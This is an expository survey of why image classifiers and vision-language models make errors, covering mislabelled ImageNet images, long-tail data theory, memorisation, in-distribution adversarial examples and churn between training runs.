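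Guo measured the effect using Volkov and colleagues' new labels. After he set aside images that the annotators were unsure about and accepted equivalent class names, 11.1% of ImageNet's validation images had a wrong label. The share was 28% among the images that a single ResNet-50 gets wrong, against 61% among those that defeat all 66 classifiers. The calculation is simple:

θ = π × c / f

π is the share of wrong labels in the whole collection, and θ is their share among the images that pass the screen. The screen passes a fraction f of all images and a fraction c of the wrongly labelled ones. If π is 11.1%, f is 3.8% and θ is 61%, then c is about 21%. Less than 2% of the correctly labelled images pass, so wrongly labelled images are about 12 times as likely to pass as correctly labelled ones.

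Another 26% of the surviving images are also unsuitable for a researcher looking for hard images, because they have a correct label but show several labelled objects, and the classifiers may have identified a different one. Only 11%, the 204 images on Guo's list, show a single correctly labelled object that none of the 66 classifiers identifies.

The result holds with another team's labels and on another collection of images. With an older set of corrected labels, 69% of the survivors have wrong labels, instead of 61%. On ImageNet-V2, all 66 classifiers get the same 726 of the 10,000 images wrong, and an independent relabelling found that 67% of those had a wrong label.

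Some published test sets have the same problem. ImageNet-Hard was built from images that CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, misclassified in all 324 zoomed views tested. The ImageNet-Hard paper reports that 2,280 images with debatable labels were then removed, and estimates that 14.7% of the remaining labels were still faulty. About half of the set comes from ImageNet, so Guo could compare those images with the new labels. On 32% of them, none of the accepted answers was correct. Volkov and colleagues, using a different method, estimated that test sets derived from ImageNet have 1.7 to 5.8 times its rate of label errors.

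ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues' set of photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies, seems to be more accurately labeled. Guo had one person relabel a sample of 200 without seeing any model's answers. That person could judge 140 of them and found wrong labels on 10% of those, about the same share as in ImageNet as a whole. The other 60 were too unclear to judge, so the share in the full sample could be anywhere from 7% to 37%. The labels are probably this accurate partly because, after the photographs were screened for model errors, people picked out clear ones of single objects. When Guo applied a similar screen to ImageNet's own images without that step, 24% of the selected images had wrong labels.

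Anyone who builds a test set from model failures should therefore check the labels again after the screen. Checking them beforehand helps less, because the screen concentrates the mistakes that the first check missed. If 2% of 10,000 checked images still have a wrong label, and a screen removes 90% of the correctly labelled images but none of the mislabelled ones, the share of wrong labels rises from 2% to about 17%. Guo also recommends running the same screen on a collection that people have already relabelled, to see how many wrong labels it lets through.

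Some images remain hard to classify even after their labels are checked. Guo took the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of his 66 classifiers got wrong and tested 36 other models on them, including some trained on billions of images. These models classified 22% correctly, and about half of their errors were on images with wrong labels. Guo then kept the 444 images for which two independent relabellings agreed that the labelled class was the only one present. The same models scored 44% on these. Guo obtained 265 images from ImageNet-V2 in the same way, and the models scored 45% on them. There are fewer real errors than the raw lists contain, but different classifiers share many of them.

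### General-purpose models

General-purpose models can answer written questions about a picture, so researchers can test them on much more than a fixed list of classes. They also make mistakes on questions that people find easy.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 such questions, some with images and some in text alone. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, each built from a starting question that had to test a single skill, be easy to explain, require no expertise and make a wrong answer look absurd. At least one of five models also had to get the starting question wrong at least once in four tries. Kelly and colleagues did this screening in May and June 2026,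 with models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

They then tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer every variant in a family correctly on every try, the average for these five fell to 85.8%. Small error rates add up, so a model that is right 97% of the time on each of four independent tries gets all four right only about 89% of the time. All five models scored 100% when one success per family was enough, which shows that they could answer questions in every family, but not reliably.

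Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less with these than with text and symbols. The 73% is a share of errors, not the rate at which the models misread pictures, so it depends partly on how many of the questions involve images.

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower score. The researchers collected 2,876 questions about images. Each question had to be clear, have one answer and be answerable from the picture but not from the text alone. Three people working independently also had to answer it correctly. The researchers then removed questions that current models already answered reliably. The best of eight models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of the remaining questions, even though one correct answer in three tries was enough. It solved 27.5% of the counting questions.

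Some of the mistakes resemble those of image classifiers. Four leading models all transcribed the misspelled word "cirto" in a speech bubble as "grito", Spanish for "shout", in each of three tries. In another picture, zigzag stripes conceal a panda, and the models' answers were cats, tigers and a fox. Su and colleagues present these as illustrations and do not claim to know how common each kind of mistake is or what causes it.

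The two scores differ so much partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a question if one of five older models had failed on it once, so newer models can answer most of them. Su and colleagues removed the questions that current models answered easily, which lowers every score. As they point out, the scores therefore do not estimate how often models make mistakes in everyday use. They also checked the answers before removing the easy questions, so any wrong answers they missed are probably most common among the questions that every model failed. There were 461 such questions in an earlier round of testing.

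Models can do badly on easy visual questions even when nobody has chosen the questions for being hard for models. For *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), Guo, Gu and colleagues had people write 3,466 questions about pictures and videos, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Three rounds of human review left 522 questions on which the reviewers agreed. People answered 93.1% of them correctly, while GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, answered 53.6% correctly. Although the reviewers had rejected questions that a close-up of the picture would settle, the researchers attributed 53% of the models' failures to perception. In 20% of the failures, the main problem was misidentifying an object, a person or someone's role.

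## Rare kinds of image and how much data they need

Some of the real errors on ImageNet involve objects that look unusual, like the stove that a classifier called a hamper. An obvious explanation is that the training set contained too few images like it. Photographs differ in so many ways that most kinds of image are rare. Together these rare kinds form the tail of the distribution and can make up a noticeable share of the images a classifier has to handle. A simple model shows why the tail takes so much data to learn.

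### A model of the tail

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) analyses a learner that only memorises. In its model, every image belongs to one of infinitely many kinds, and all images of the same kind have the same label. The learner stores the label of each kind in its training set, so it classifies an image correctly if it has seen that kind before and incorrectly otherwise.

Suppose kind k has probability θ_k and the training set has n images. The next image causes an error if it is of kind k, which has probability θ_k, and none of the n training images were, which has probability (1 − θ_k)ⁿ. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected error:

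E_n = Σ_k θ_k (1 − θ_k)ⁿ

Without a tail of rare kinds, the error falls very quickly as the training set grows. With 1,000 equally common kinds, the error after n training images is about e^(−n/1000), so 10,000 images bring it down to about 1 in 22,000.

Real data often has a long tail. In the first 20,469 words of one book that Hutter examined, more than half of the different words appeared only once. People usually describe such a tail with a power law, in which the kth most common kind has a probability proportional to k^−(1+a) for some positive a. A smaller a means a heavier tail.

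We can work out roughly how the error falls in this case:

1. A kind with a probability well above 1/n has almost certainly appeared in the training set, and a kind with a probability well below 1/n almost certainly hasn't. The boundary is the kind K whose probability is about 1/n.
2. Setting K^−(1+a) equal to 1/n, and ignoring constants, gives K = n^(1/(1+a)).
3. The error is about the total probability of all the kinds beyond K. The sum of k^−(1+a) from K onwards is close to K^(−a)/a, so the error is proportional to K^(−a).
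4. Substituting for K makes the error proportional to n^(−a/(1+a)).

When a = 1, the error is proportional to 1/√n, so cutting it tenfold takes 100 times as much data. If the probabilities are close to 1/k² in the tail, Hutter's fuller calculation gives an error of about 0.886/√n, which is 0.89% with 10,000 images and 0.089% with a million. When the tail is heavier, with a = 0.1, the exponent is only 1/11, and cutting the error tenfold takes 100 billion times as much data.

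In this model, most errors involve kinds of image with a probability near 1/n, because more common kinds are already in the training set and much rarer ones seldom appear. A typical error involves a kind that occurs about once in 10,000 images if there are 10,000 training images, and about once in a million if there are a million. However large the training set is, the remaining errors are on kinds it does not contain, so nobody can list those kinds by studying it.

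Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as an account of deep learning. A neural network can classify many kinds of image it has never seen, because they resemble ones it has, and it can fail on kinds it has seen. The model also assumes a fixed division of images into kinds, but Hutter thinks the right division more plausibly depends on how much data there is. The shape of the error curve also depends on what a model assumes about the data. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) deals with data that hidden rules build up in layers, roughly as parts make up an object. If all the rules are equally common, the error follows an S-shaped curve, staying high until there is enough data to detect the rules and then dropping. A real classifier therefore can't be expected to match Hutter's exact exponent.

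### Estimating how much is missing

Engineers can estimate the chance that the next image will be of a kind they haven't seen, even if they don't know how probable each kind is. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. The estimate is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in a collection, divided by the number of images. If 120 kinds appear exactly once in a collection of 10,000 images, the chance that the next image is of an unseen kind is about 120/10,000, or 1.2%.

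This works because an image picked at random from the collection has a 1.2% chance of being the only one of its kind, and so of being new to anyone who had seen only the other 9,999. The next image to arrive has almost the same chance of being new, provided it comes from the same source. In the notation of the model above, the expected number of kinds seen once is n Σ θ_k (1 − θ_k)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives exactly the error of the remembering learner with n − 1 training images, whatever the probabilities are.

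The same reasoning applies to kinds that have already appeared. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) gives the general relation, which estimates the total probability of kinds seen k times from the number of kinds seen k + 1 times. For example, if 50 kinds in the collection appeared exactly twice, the 120 kinds that appeared once have a total probability of about 2 × 50/10,000, or 1%.

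*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) guarantees that, for any distribution, with 10,000 images the unseen share has less than a 2% chance of being at least 2 percentage points above its average. This guarantee is weak when the estimated share is only 1.2%. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no method can be reliably accurate, relative to the size of the unseen share, without assuming something about the distribution. But *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that when the distribution has a long tail that follows a power law, the Good–Turing estimate approaches the true share about as fast as any estimate can.

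The 1.2% is the size of the gap in the collection, and we can tell almost nothing from it about what is missing. We would expect 120 kinds seen once if there were about 120 unseen kinds that each occur once in 10,000 images, or if there were nearly 12,000 that each occur once in a million. The number of kinds seen twice would help distinguish these cases, but we can't tell from any count whether the missing kinds are odd stoves or odd dogs. *Two Questions about Data-Oriented Parsing*, which applies the method to language, points out that the method gives every unseen type the same probability, and that calculating this probability requires knowing how many types exist.

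The 1.2% figure would estimate a real classifier's error rate only if the classifier misclassified every image of an unseen kind and no image of a seen kind.

### Why classifiers memorise single examples

Kinds of image that appear only once in the training data also affect how a classifier should learn. Large neural networks usually fit nearly all their training images, including strange and mislabelled ones. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that a learner must memorise unusual images to get close to the best possible accuracy on long-tailed data. This differs from the standard theory, in which such memorising is a fault because it seems unlikely to help with new images.

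A training set of n images might contain only one photograph of a dog in a raincoat. Memorising it will help if such photographs make up about 1/n of all images, because another is then likely to turn up among the next n, but it is almost useless if they are far rarer. One example is not enough to determine which is the case. In a long-tailed distribution, kinds with a frequency of about 1/n together make up a large share of images, so ignoring every image that is the only one of its kind would substantially raise the error rate. The learner therefore has to memorise the useless ones too.

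The argument also applies to some wrong labels. If a mislabelled image resembles nothing else in the training set, the learner has no better evidence of its class than the recorded label. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, likewise says that during training, mislabelled images are statistically indistinguishable from useful examples of rare kinds.

Feldman turned this into a theorem. For images that are the only ones of their kind in the training set, it implies:

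expected error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of these images the learner gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once in n images. The proof assumes that the learner has no prior information about which kinds are common. If labels are correct, the best answer for a kind in the training set is its recorded label. Any other answer raises the error rate by that kind's frequency, which averages τ₁ for kinds seen once.

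Feldman gives an example with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training images, in which the frequency of the kth most common kind is proportional to 1/k. About 17% of the images are then the only ones of their kind, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. A learner that guesses the labels of these images from ten equally common classes gets about nine-tenths of them wrong. This puts its error rate on new images about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate of about 15%.

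The theorem applies most clearly when a learner cannot work out the label of a rare kind from the rest of the data. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such settings represent more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features, a possible benefit that the theorem leaves out.

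### Testing the theory by leaving images out

If the theory is right, classifiers should get some test images right largely because of one training image. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for such test images. They measured how memorised a training image is by how much more often classifiers get it right when it is in the training set than when it is left out. They defined its influence on a test image as the difference that including it in the training set makes to how often classifiers get the test image right.

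Measuring this directly would require retraining a model many times for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 copies of ResNet-50, each on a random 70% of the images. Any given image was in the training set of about 1,400 copies and missing from about 600, so they could compare the two groups to get an estimate for every image from the same 2,000 copies.

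About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3, meaning that training on the image raised the share of classifiers that got it right by at least 30 percentage points. Removing all of these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, whereas removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. Some of the memorised images were mislabelled or ambiguous, but as a group they were more useful than average.

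Feldman and Zhang then searched for pairs of one training image and one test image from the same class. The training image had to have a memorisation score of at least 0.25, and including it in training had to raise the share of classifiers that got the test image right by at least 15 percentage points. They repeated the search on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

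| Collection | Pairs found | Test images in them | Share of test set | Test images that depend on a single training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

To a human eye, most pairs looked very similar. Those with an influence above 0.4 were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, which result from how people collected the images and are not evidence of rare kinds. But more than 80% of the pairs had an influence below 0.4, and most of these did not come from the same set of photographs.

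To measure how much these pairs matter in CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang removed the training images in the pairs and retrained. Overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss.

This is good evidence for the mechanism, and it helps explain why some errors are so hard to foresee. Whether a classifier recognises an unusual object can depend on whether the training set happened to include one similar photograph.

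These results don't show that rarity causes most errors. On CIFAR-100, the classifier trained on all the images gets about 24% of the test set wrong, and the 888 test images contribute only about 2.5 of those percentage points. However, the method can find a rare kind only if the training set contains an example of it. If a test image has no similar training image, there is nothing to leave out, so the experiment misses the kinds that the remembering learner gets wrong.

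### Counting concepts in training data

Another approach is to count how often something appears in the training data and compare this with how well models recognise it. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) did this for CLIP, which learns from images and captions collected from the web. CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with the names of the possible classes. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model has had no training on labelled examples for that task.

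Udandarao and colleagues listed 4,029 concepts, such as the names of ImageNet's classes, and searched for them in four large collections of captioned images used to train CLIP models. They searched the captions for the words and the pictures with a separate image-tagging model, then counted the examples in which a concept appeared in both. They needed both searches because captions often describe pictures poorly. The caption and picture had no concept in common in 5% to 36% of examples, depending on the collection.

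Across 17 classification tasks and several model designs, average accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of examples of a concept, so each tenfold increase in examples added about the same number of percentage points. If a tenfold increase added 10 points, raising accuracy on a concept from 60% to 80% would take a hundred times as many examples. This relationship differs from the power law in the remembering model, which describes how total error falls as the whole training set grows. Udandarao and colleagues compared common and rare concepts within the same training set.

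Common concepts might do better because the training data is more likely to contain near-copies of their test images. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues compared a CLIP model trained on 200 million examples with one trained after removing the 50 million most similar to the test images. Accuracy dropped substantially, but it still rose in a straight line with the logarithm of a concept's frequency. The same pattern appeared in models trained only on 30 million computer-generated images and captions, which had a different mix of concepts.

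More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the collections, and mostly the same concepts were rare in each. Udandarao and colleagues built a test set called "Let It Wag!" from 130,000 photographs of the 290 least frequent concepts, such as eggnog and the wormsnake. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points, though the gap was smaller for larger models. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, since a wormsnake is also easy to confuse with other snakes.

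Later work mostly supports the link:

- *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) reports that CLIP's performance on combinations of objects is predictable from how often each object appears separately in the training data.
- *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) looks at properties such as texture, weather and camera angle. Two CLIP-type models generally did better on groups of properties that captions mention more often.
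- Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, found that performance on many common Western-centred tests hardly improved at a scale of 100 billion examples. Tests of cultural diversity gained more, which they attribute to better coverage of rare concepts.

These results are correlations, or come from changing the whole training set at once. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) comes closer to testing the cause, because the researchers changed how often a model saw rare concepts. Their model did better on rare ImageNet classes than a comparison model that processed twice as many examples, and it lost very little on common classes. The frequency of a concept in training therefore seems to affect how well a model recognizes it, at least for models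 of this type.

A concept's frequency in the training data is still a poor guide to individual cases. The straight lines of Udandarao and colleagues connect averages for groups of concepts with similar counts, which can hide large differences within each group. Some of the lines also dip slightly for the most common concepts, and some frequent classes also did badly in the 2026 experiment. The training method also matters, and *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) investigates why CLIP handles uneven data as well as it does.

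The number of images per class explains even less about the errors of a classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels. ImageNet has an average of about 1,281 training photographs per class, which means few of its classes are rare in the way that wormsnakes are rare on the web. If rarity causes this classifier's errors, particular kinds of image within a class must be rare.

### What counts as a kind of image

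There is no natural list of these kinds, so an analyst has to choose one, and the choice determines how much of the data is rare. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) demonstrates this with 1,533 short motion-sensor recordings of two people doing various activities. Sorted by activity alone, the recordings fell into 14 groups. Adding the tilt of the chest sensor made 44 groups, and adding the intensity of movement made 78. The share of recordings in groups with too few examples rose each time, although the recordings were the same.

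Pal and colleagues described another set of recordings in still finer detail and found that about 95% of the data fell into groups with fewer than five examples. They got the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and concluded that poor coverage is a general property of machine learning. But the match could be a coincidence, and coarser descriptions would have lowered both figures.

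The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next image will be of a new kind depends on how finely we divide images into kinds. If every distinct grid of pixels is its own kind, practically every photograph is the only one of its kind and the next is almost certain to be new, whereas the estimate is zero if all photographs are one kind. A useful division lies between these extremes, and the one that matters is the one the classifier depends on. Feldman notes that the groups in the theory need not match any human category, because they result from how the learning algorithm represents images. The classifier may represent two photographs very differently even if a person would group them together, so a count based on human categories can miss a shortage of examples.

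Saying that a misclassified image is rare does not explain the error if the same could be said of images the model labelled correctly. For example, someone might explain the photograph of dough that a model labelled "jigsaw puzzle" by saying that dough in jigsaw-like pieces is rare. This may be true, but the person chose that description after seeing the error. Many photographs of dough that the model labelled correctly would also seem rare if described in as much detail, perhaps as dough on a blue cloth beside a cracked bowl.

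To avoid this, an engineer has to define the kind of image before looking at the errors and count its images without using the classifier's answers. The classifier should then have a higher error rate across all images of that kind, including the ones it gets right. Udandarao and colleagues do this for broad concepts by counting them with captions and a separate tagging model. Feldman and Zhang do not measure rarity independently, since they identify unusual training images by how badly classifiers do on them when trained without them. Their stronger evidence is that training on these images also helps classifiers recognize similar ones.

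Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, defined their groups in advance. An expert lists properties that can vary, such as background or lighting, and every combination of values is a subgroup. Ten properties with five values each give 9,765,625 subgroups. Many of these may not appear in any labelled collection, so Metzen and colleagues used an image generator to produce examples from written descriptions. They tested a selection of subgroups that covered the smaller combinations of properties.

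Researchers found subgroups of minivans that ImageNet classifiers often got wrong, but the errors depended on the classifier. VGG16 tended to misclassify one subgroup as snowplows, while ResNet-50 tended to misclassify another as police vans. Models trained on the same photographs get the same number of examples of each subgroup, so that number alone cannot explain why they fail differently.

A classifier can also do badly on a group for reasons unrelated to the group's size. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), who developed *Domino*, a method of finding groups with high error rates, surveyed published examples and identified rarity, misleading correlations and wrong labels as three common causes. They reproduced all three in their tests. To create rare groups, they made a subclass only 1% to 10% of its class. For wrong labels, they corrupted up to 30% of the labels in a subclass. Wrong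 labels can make a classifier fail on a group however many examples the group has.

Even a careful count of training examples supports only a claim about error rates. Suppose an engineer had defined "dough in jigsaw-like pieces" beforehand, found three examples in the training set, and measured an error rate of 30% on new photographs of it, compared with 3% for other dough. Rarity would then be a plausible reason for the higher rate. But the classifier would still classify 70% of these photographs correctly, and the engineer could not use the count to predict which ones it would get wrong, because they all belong to the same rare kind.

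## Errors among common images and between training runs

Rare kinds of image explain some errors, but classifiers also fail on data with no rare kinds. Researchers can check this by generating the data themselves, so that they know exactly how common each kind of image is.

### Searching inside a known distribution

In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) used computer graphics to make about half a million pictures of objects in 11 categories. Each category had 40 three-dimensional models, and a program rendered each model 1,000 times. For every picture, the program randomly chose the camera's position, direction, tilt and field of view, and the position, size and colour of one to four lights. By design, no object or viewpoint was rarer than another. All the objects had the same plain surface and background, so texture and scenery could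 not cause errors.

Seven classifiers were between 58% and 82% accurate on new pictures from the same program. Madan and colleagues plotted the camera settings of the misclassified pictures and found no clear pattern. For example, upside-down objects are harder for people to recognize, but they did not stand out among the classifiers' errors.

The researchers then searched for errors close to pictures that the classifier got right. Starting from one such picture, they tried slightly different camera settings, kept those that made the classifier least confident, and varied these again, for up to 15 rounds. They stopped as soon as the classifier gave a wrong answer. They did not edit any pixels, and the program could have drawn every one of the pictures by chance. The table gives the share of searches that found an error, from ten repeats with 20 starting pictures each.

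| Classifier | Accuracy | Error found by moving the camera | Error found by changing the lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 36% |
| Anti-Aliased Network | 82% | 45% | 40% |
| Truly Shift Invariant Network | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 65% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 51% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 55% |

For ResNet18, the average camera change was only 1.83% of the possible range. But ResNet18 misclassifies a quarter of random pictures, so it is unsurprising that a search often finds an error nearby. These results are therefore weak evidence about classifiers that rarely fail.

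The rarity of exact views also cannot explain why the classifier fails on some pictures and not others. A picture with one light has 21 settings, so 1,000 pictures per object leave large gaps between them, but the gaps are about as large around the pictures that the classifier gets right.

Madan and colleagues also used another program to generate new views of real ImageNet photographs, and again found errors when they searched these views. They could not be sure that the views belonged to ImageNet's distribution. A later abstract, *In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search*, extends the finding to Co3D, another image collection.

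To study more accurate classifiers, the researchers used lists of numbers instead of pictures. In one class every number lay between −10 and 10, and in the other every number lay between 20 and 40, so a single number is enough to tell them apart. Networks with more than 99% accuracy still had errors near almost every correctly classified list, unless the training set was very large. Increasing the list length from 20 numbers to 100 multiplied the training data needed to avoid these errors by almost a hundred. With 500 numbers per list, even 10 million training examples were not enough.

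### Two concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies an even simpler task. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier must decide from the 500 coordinates which sphere the point is on. All points on a sphere are equally likely, and a sphere looks the same from every direction, so no point is more unusual than another.

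The researchers trained a neural network on 50 million points and tested it on 10 million new ones from each sphere, and it made no errors. They then started from correctly classified points and moved each one step by step in the direction that increased the loss, returning it to its sphere after every step. This search found errors, and the nearest one it found was on average only 0.18 away from a random starting point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

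A second, simpler network makes it possible to see why. After a rotation of the coordinates, it answers "inner sphere" whenever

Σ_i α_i z_i² < 1

where the z_i are the 500 coordinates of the point and the α_i are numbers set by training. On the inner sphere the squares add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the α_i. On the outer sphere they add up to 1.69. The network is therefore perfect only if every α_i lies between 1/1.69, or about 0.59, and 1. If one of them is 1.2, for example, the network misclassifies the point on the inner sphere that lies exactly along that axis.

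When Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on a million points, it also made no errors on 20 million test points, yet most of its α_i were outside the correct range. They report the number as both 325 and 394 of the 500. A random point spreads its weight over all 500 coordinates, so the α_i that are too high offset those that are too low. Only a point that puts most of its weight on a few bad coordinates causes an error. Their estimates of the error rate range from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹¹, and even the highest implies only one error per 100 billion random points.

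The simpler network became perfect when it trained on 50 million points. But when the researchers started it from a perfect solution and continued training, errors reappeared, because training can make the worst case worse while lowering the average loss. The task itself is not hard. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that a person would not need a million examples to notice that every point is at a distance of exactly 1 or 1.3 from the centre. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method based on the distances between points, which should make almost no errors on this data.

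Gilmer and colleagues also proved that if any classifier on this task gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong, a random point on that sphere is on average only about 0.1 away from the nearest error, however the errors are arranged. A point's closeness to correctly classified points therefore gives little reassurance that it is classified correctly too. The proof depends on the geometry of spheres, and the researchers showed that no equally general limit on this distance holds for the handwritten digits of MNIST.

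Classifiers can also misclassify real photographs that they trained on. Vasudevan and colleagues found that 797 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images are exact copies of training images, always with a different label. On the copies in their own test set, their first model had a multi-label accuracy of 93.4%, compared with 97.8% overall. When the team removed the copies from the training set and retrained the model, accuracy on these images rose only to 94.0%, so the conflicting labels were not the main reason for the lower accuracy. Many of the photographs show classes that are easy to confuse, such as two similar breeds of dog.

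### Training the same classifier twice

Some errors depend on chance during training. A network starts from random weights, and the training program shuffles the images before dividing them into batches. The program often also flips, shifts or crops images at random to add variety. If engineers repeat the training with new random choices, the resulting network has different weights and about the same accuracy, but it classifies some images differently.

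The share of inputs on which two models disagree is called churn. With f₁(x) and f₂(x) for their answers to input x:

churn = P(f₁(x) ≠ f₂(x))

Two models agree on any image they both classify correctly, so churn cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Churn can be zero even if both models are often wrong, provided they give the same wrong answers on the same images.

Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained ten copies of a network on each of five image collections, including SVHN (house numbers) and iNaturalist (plants and animals). The last two columns give churn separately for images that the first of two runs classified correctly and for those it misclassified.

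| Collection | Accuracy | Churn | Churn where the first run is right | Churn where the first run is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 5.7% | 2.6% | 53.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 26.8% | 11.4% | 68.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 15.2% | 5.9% | 44.8% |
| iNaturalist | 61.0% | 27.0% | 9.5% | 54.3% |
| SVHN | 87.2% | 14.3% | 5.9% | 70.4% |

When a model is trained twice on ImageNet, the second run misclassifies 5.9% of the images that the first run got right, which is about 4.5% of all images. Since the two runs are equally accurate, the second must also correct about as many of the first run's errors. A single run gets 24% of the images wrong, so retraining replaces almost a fifth of its errors with new ones. On CIFAR-10, it replaces about two-fifths.

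Controlling the random choices in training only partly reduces churn. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, churn was 8.0% when everything varied and 5.7% when the runs shared their starting weights. Sharing only the order of the images made almost no difference. With both fixed, churn fell to zero on ordinary processors but was still 3.7% on graphics chips, which most engineers use for training and which do not always carry out a calculation in exactly the same way. Tiny differences grow as training continues. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) confirmed an earlier finding that changing a single bit in the starting weights can cause as much disagreement as a completely new start, if training lasts long enough.

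Bhojanapalli and colleagues reduced churn on ImageNet from 15.2% to 11.1%, mainly by training two networks together and penalising them for giving different probabilities. Accuracy rose by only about half a percentage point, so most of the gain in agreement did not come from correcting errors.

### Why accuracy hardly changes between runs

Jordan trained a small network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with the same settings. Its average accuracy on the 10,000 test images was 94.42%, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 percentage points. To find out whether the best runs had produced better networks, Jordan split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their higher scores were mostly due to luck.

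The errors on different images behaved almost like independent coin flips, each with its own bias. One test image was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks and another by 60.7%. If these results were independent, 21.97% of networks would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. With ε_i for the share of runs that get image i wrong, independence implies that the variance of test accuracy is

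(1/n²) Σ_i ε_i(1 − ε_i)

If each image's result is treated as an independent coin flip, the expected standard deviation of test accuracy between runs on CIFAR-10 is 0.145 percentage points, close to the measured 0.149. With unlimited test images, these chance differences would average out. Jordan estimated that true accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of only 0.033 points on CIFAR-10, and 0.034 points in 1,000 runs on ImageNet.

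Jordan also showed why runs must differ on individual images. Suppose there are two classes, and a share q of all runs puts a certain image in class A. The runs as a group are calibrated if, among all images with the same q, a share q really belongs to class A. For example, 30% of the images that 30% of runs assign to class A should belong there. The rest of the argument is short:

1. A share q of these images belongs to class A, and a share 1 − q of the runs gets them wrong. The other images make up a share 1 − q, and a share q of the runs gets those wrong. The average error rate is therefore 2q(1 − q).
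2. Whether a random run gets one of these images right is a coin flip with a variance of q(1 − q), which is half the error rate.
3. If the flips are independent, the variance of accuracy on n test images is about the error rate divided by 2n.

For an error rate of 5% and 10,000 test images, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.16 percentage points. If a calibrated group of runs makes any errors, its test-set accuracy must therefore vary from run to run. Jordan measured true accuracy separately and found that it stays the same between runs, which calibration alone does not guarantee. The formula predicted the variation very accurately on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10.

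Two random runs also disagree on a share 2q(1 − q) of these images, so calibration makes churn equal to the error rate. Jordan proves this for any number of classes. In Bhojanapalli and colleagues' figures, the two rates are close on CIFAR-10, with 6.0% error and 5.7% churn, and on CIFAR-100, where both are about 27%. On ImageNet, the error rate is 24% but churn is only 15%. Wrong labels are probably part of the reason, because every run may give the same correct answer to a mislabelled image, which counts as an error but causes no disagreement.

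Equal accuracy on one source of images does not guarantee equal accuracy elsewhere. The accuracy of Jordan's ImageNet networks varied far more on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, with a standard deviation of 0.257 points. Madan and colleagues found a more extreme case with their lists of 20 numbers. They took a network with few errors near correctly classified points and retrained it on the same data with new initial weights. Their search for such errors succeeded from 14% of starting points on the original network and 99% on the retrained ones.

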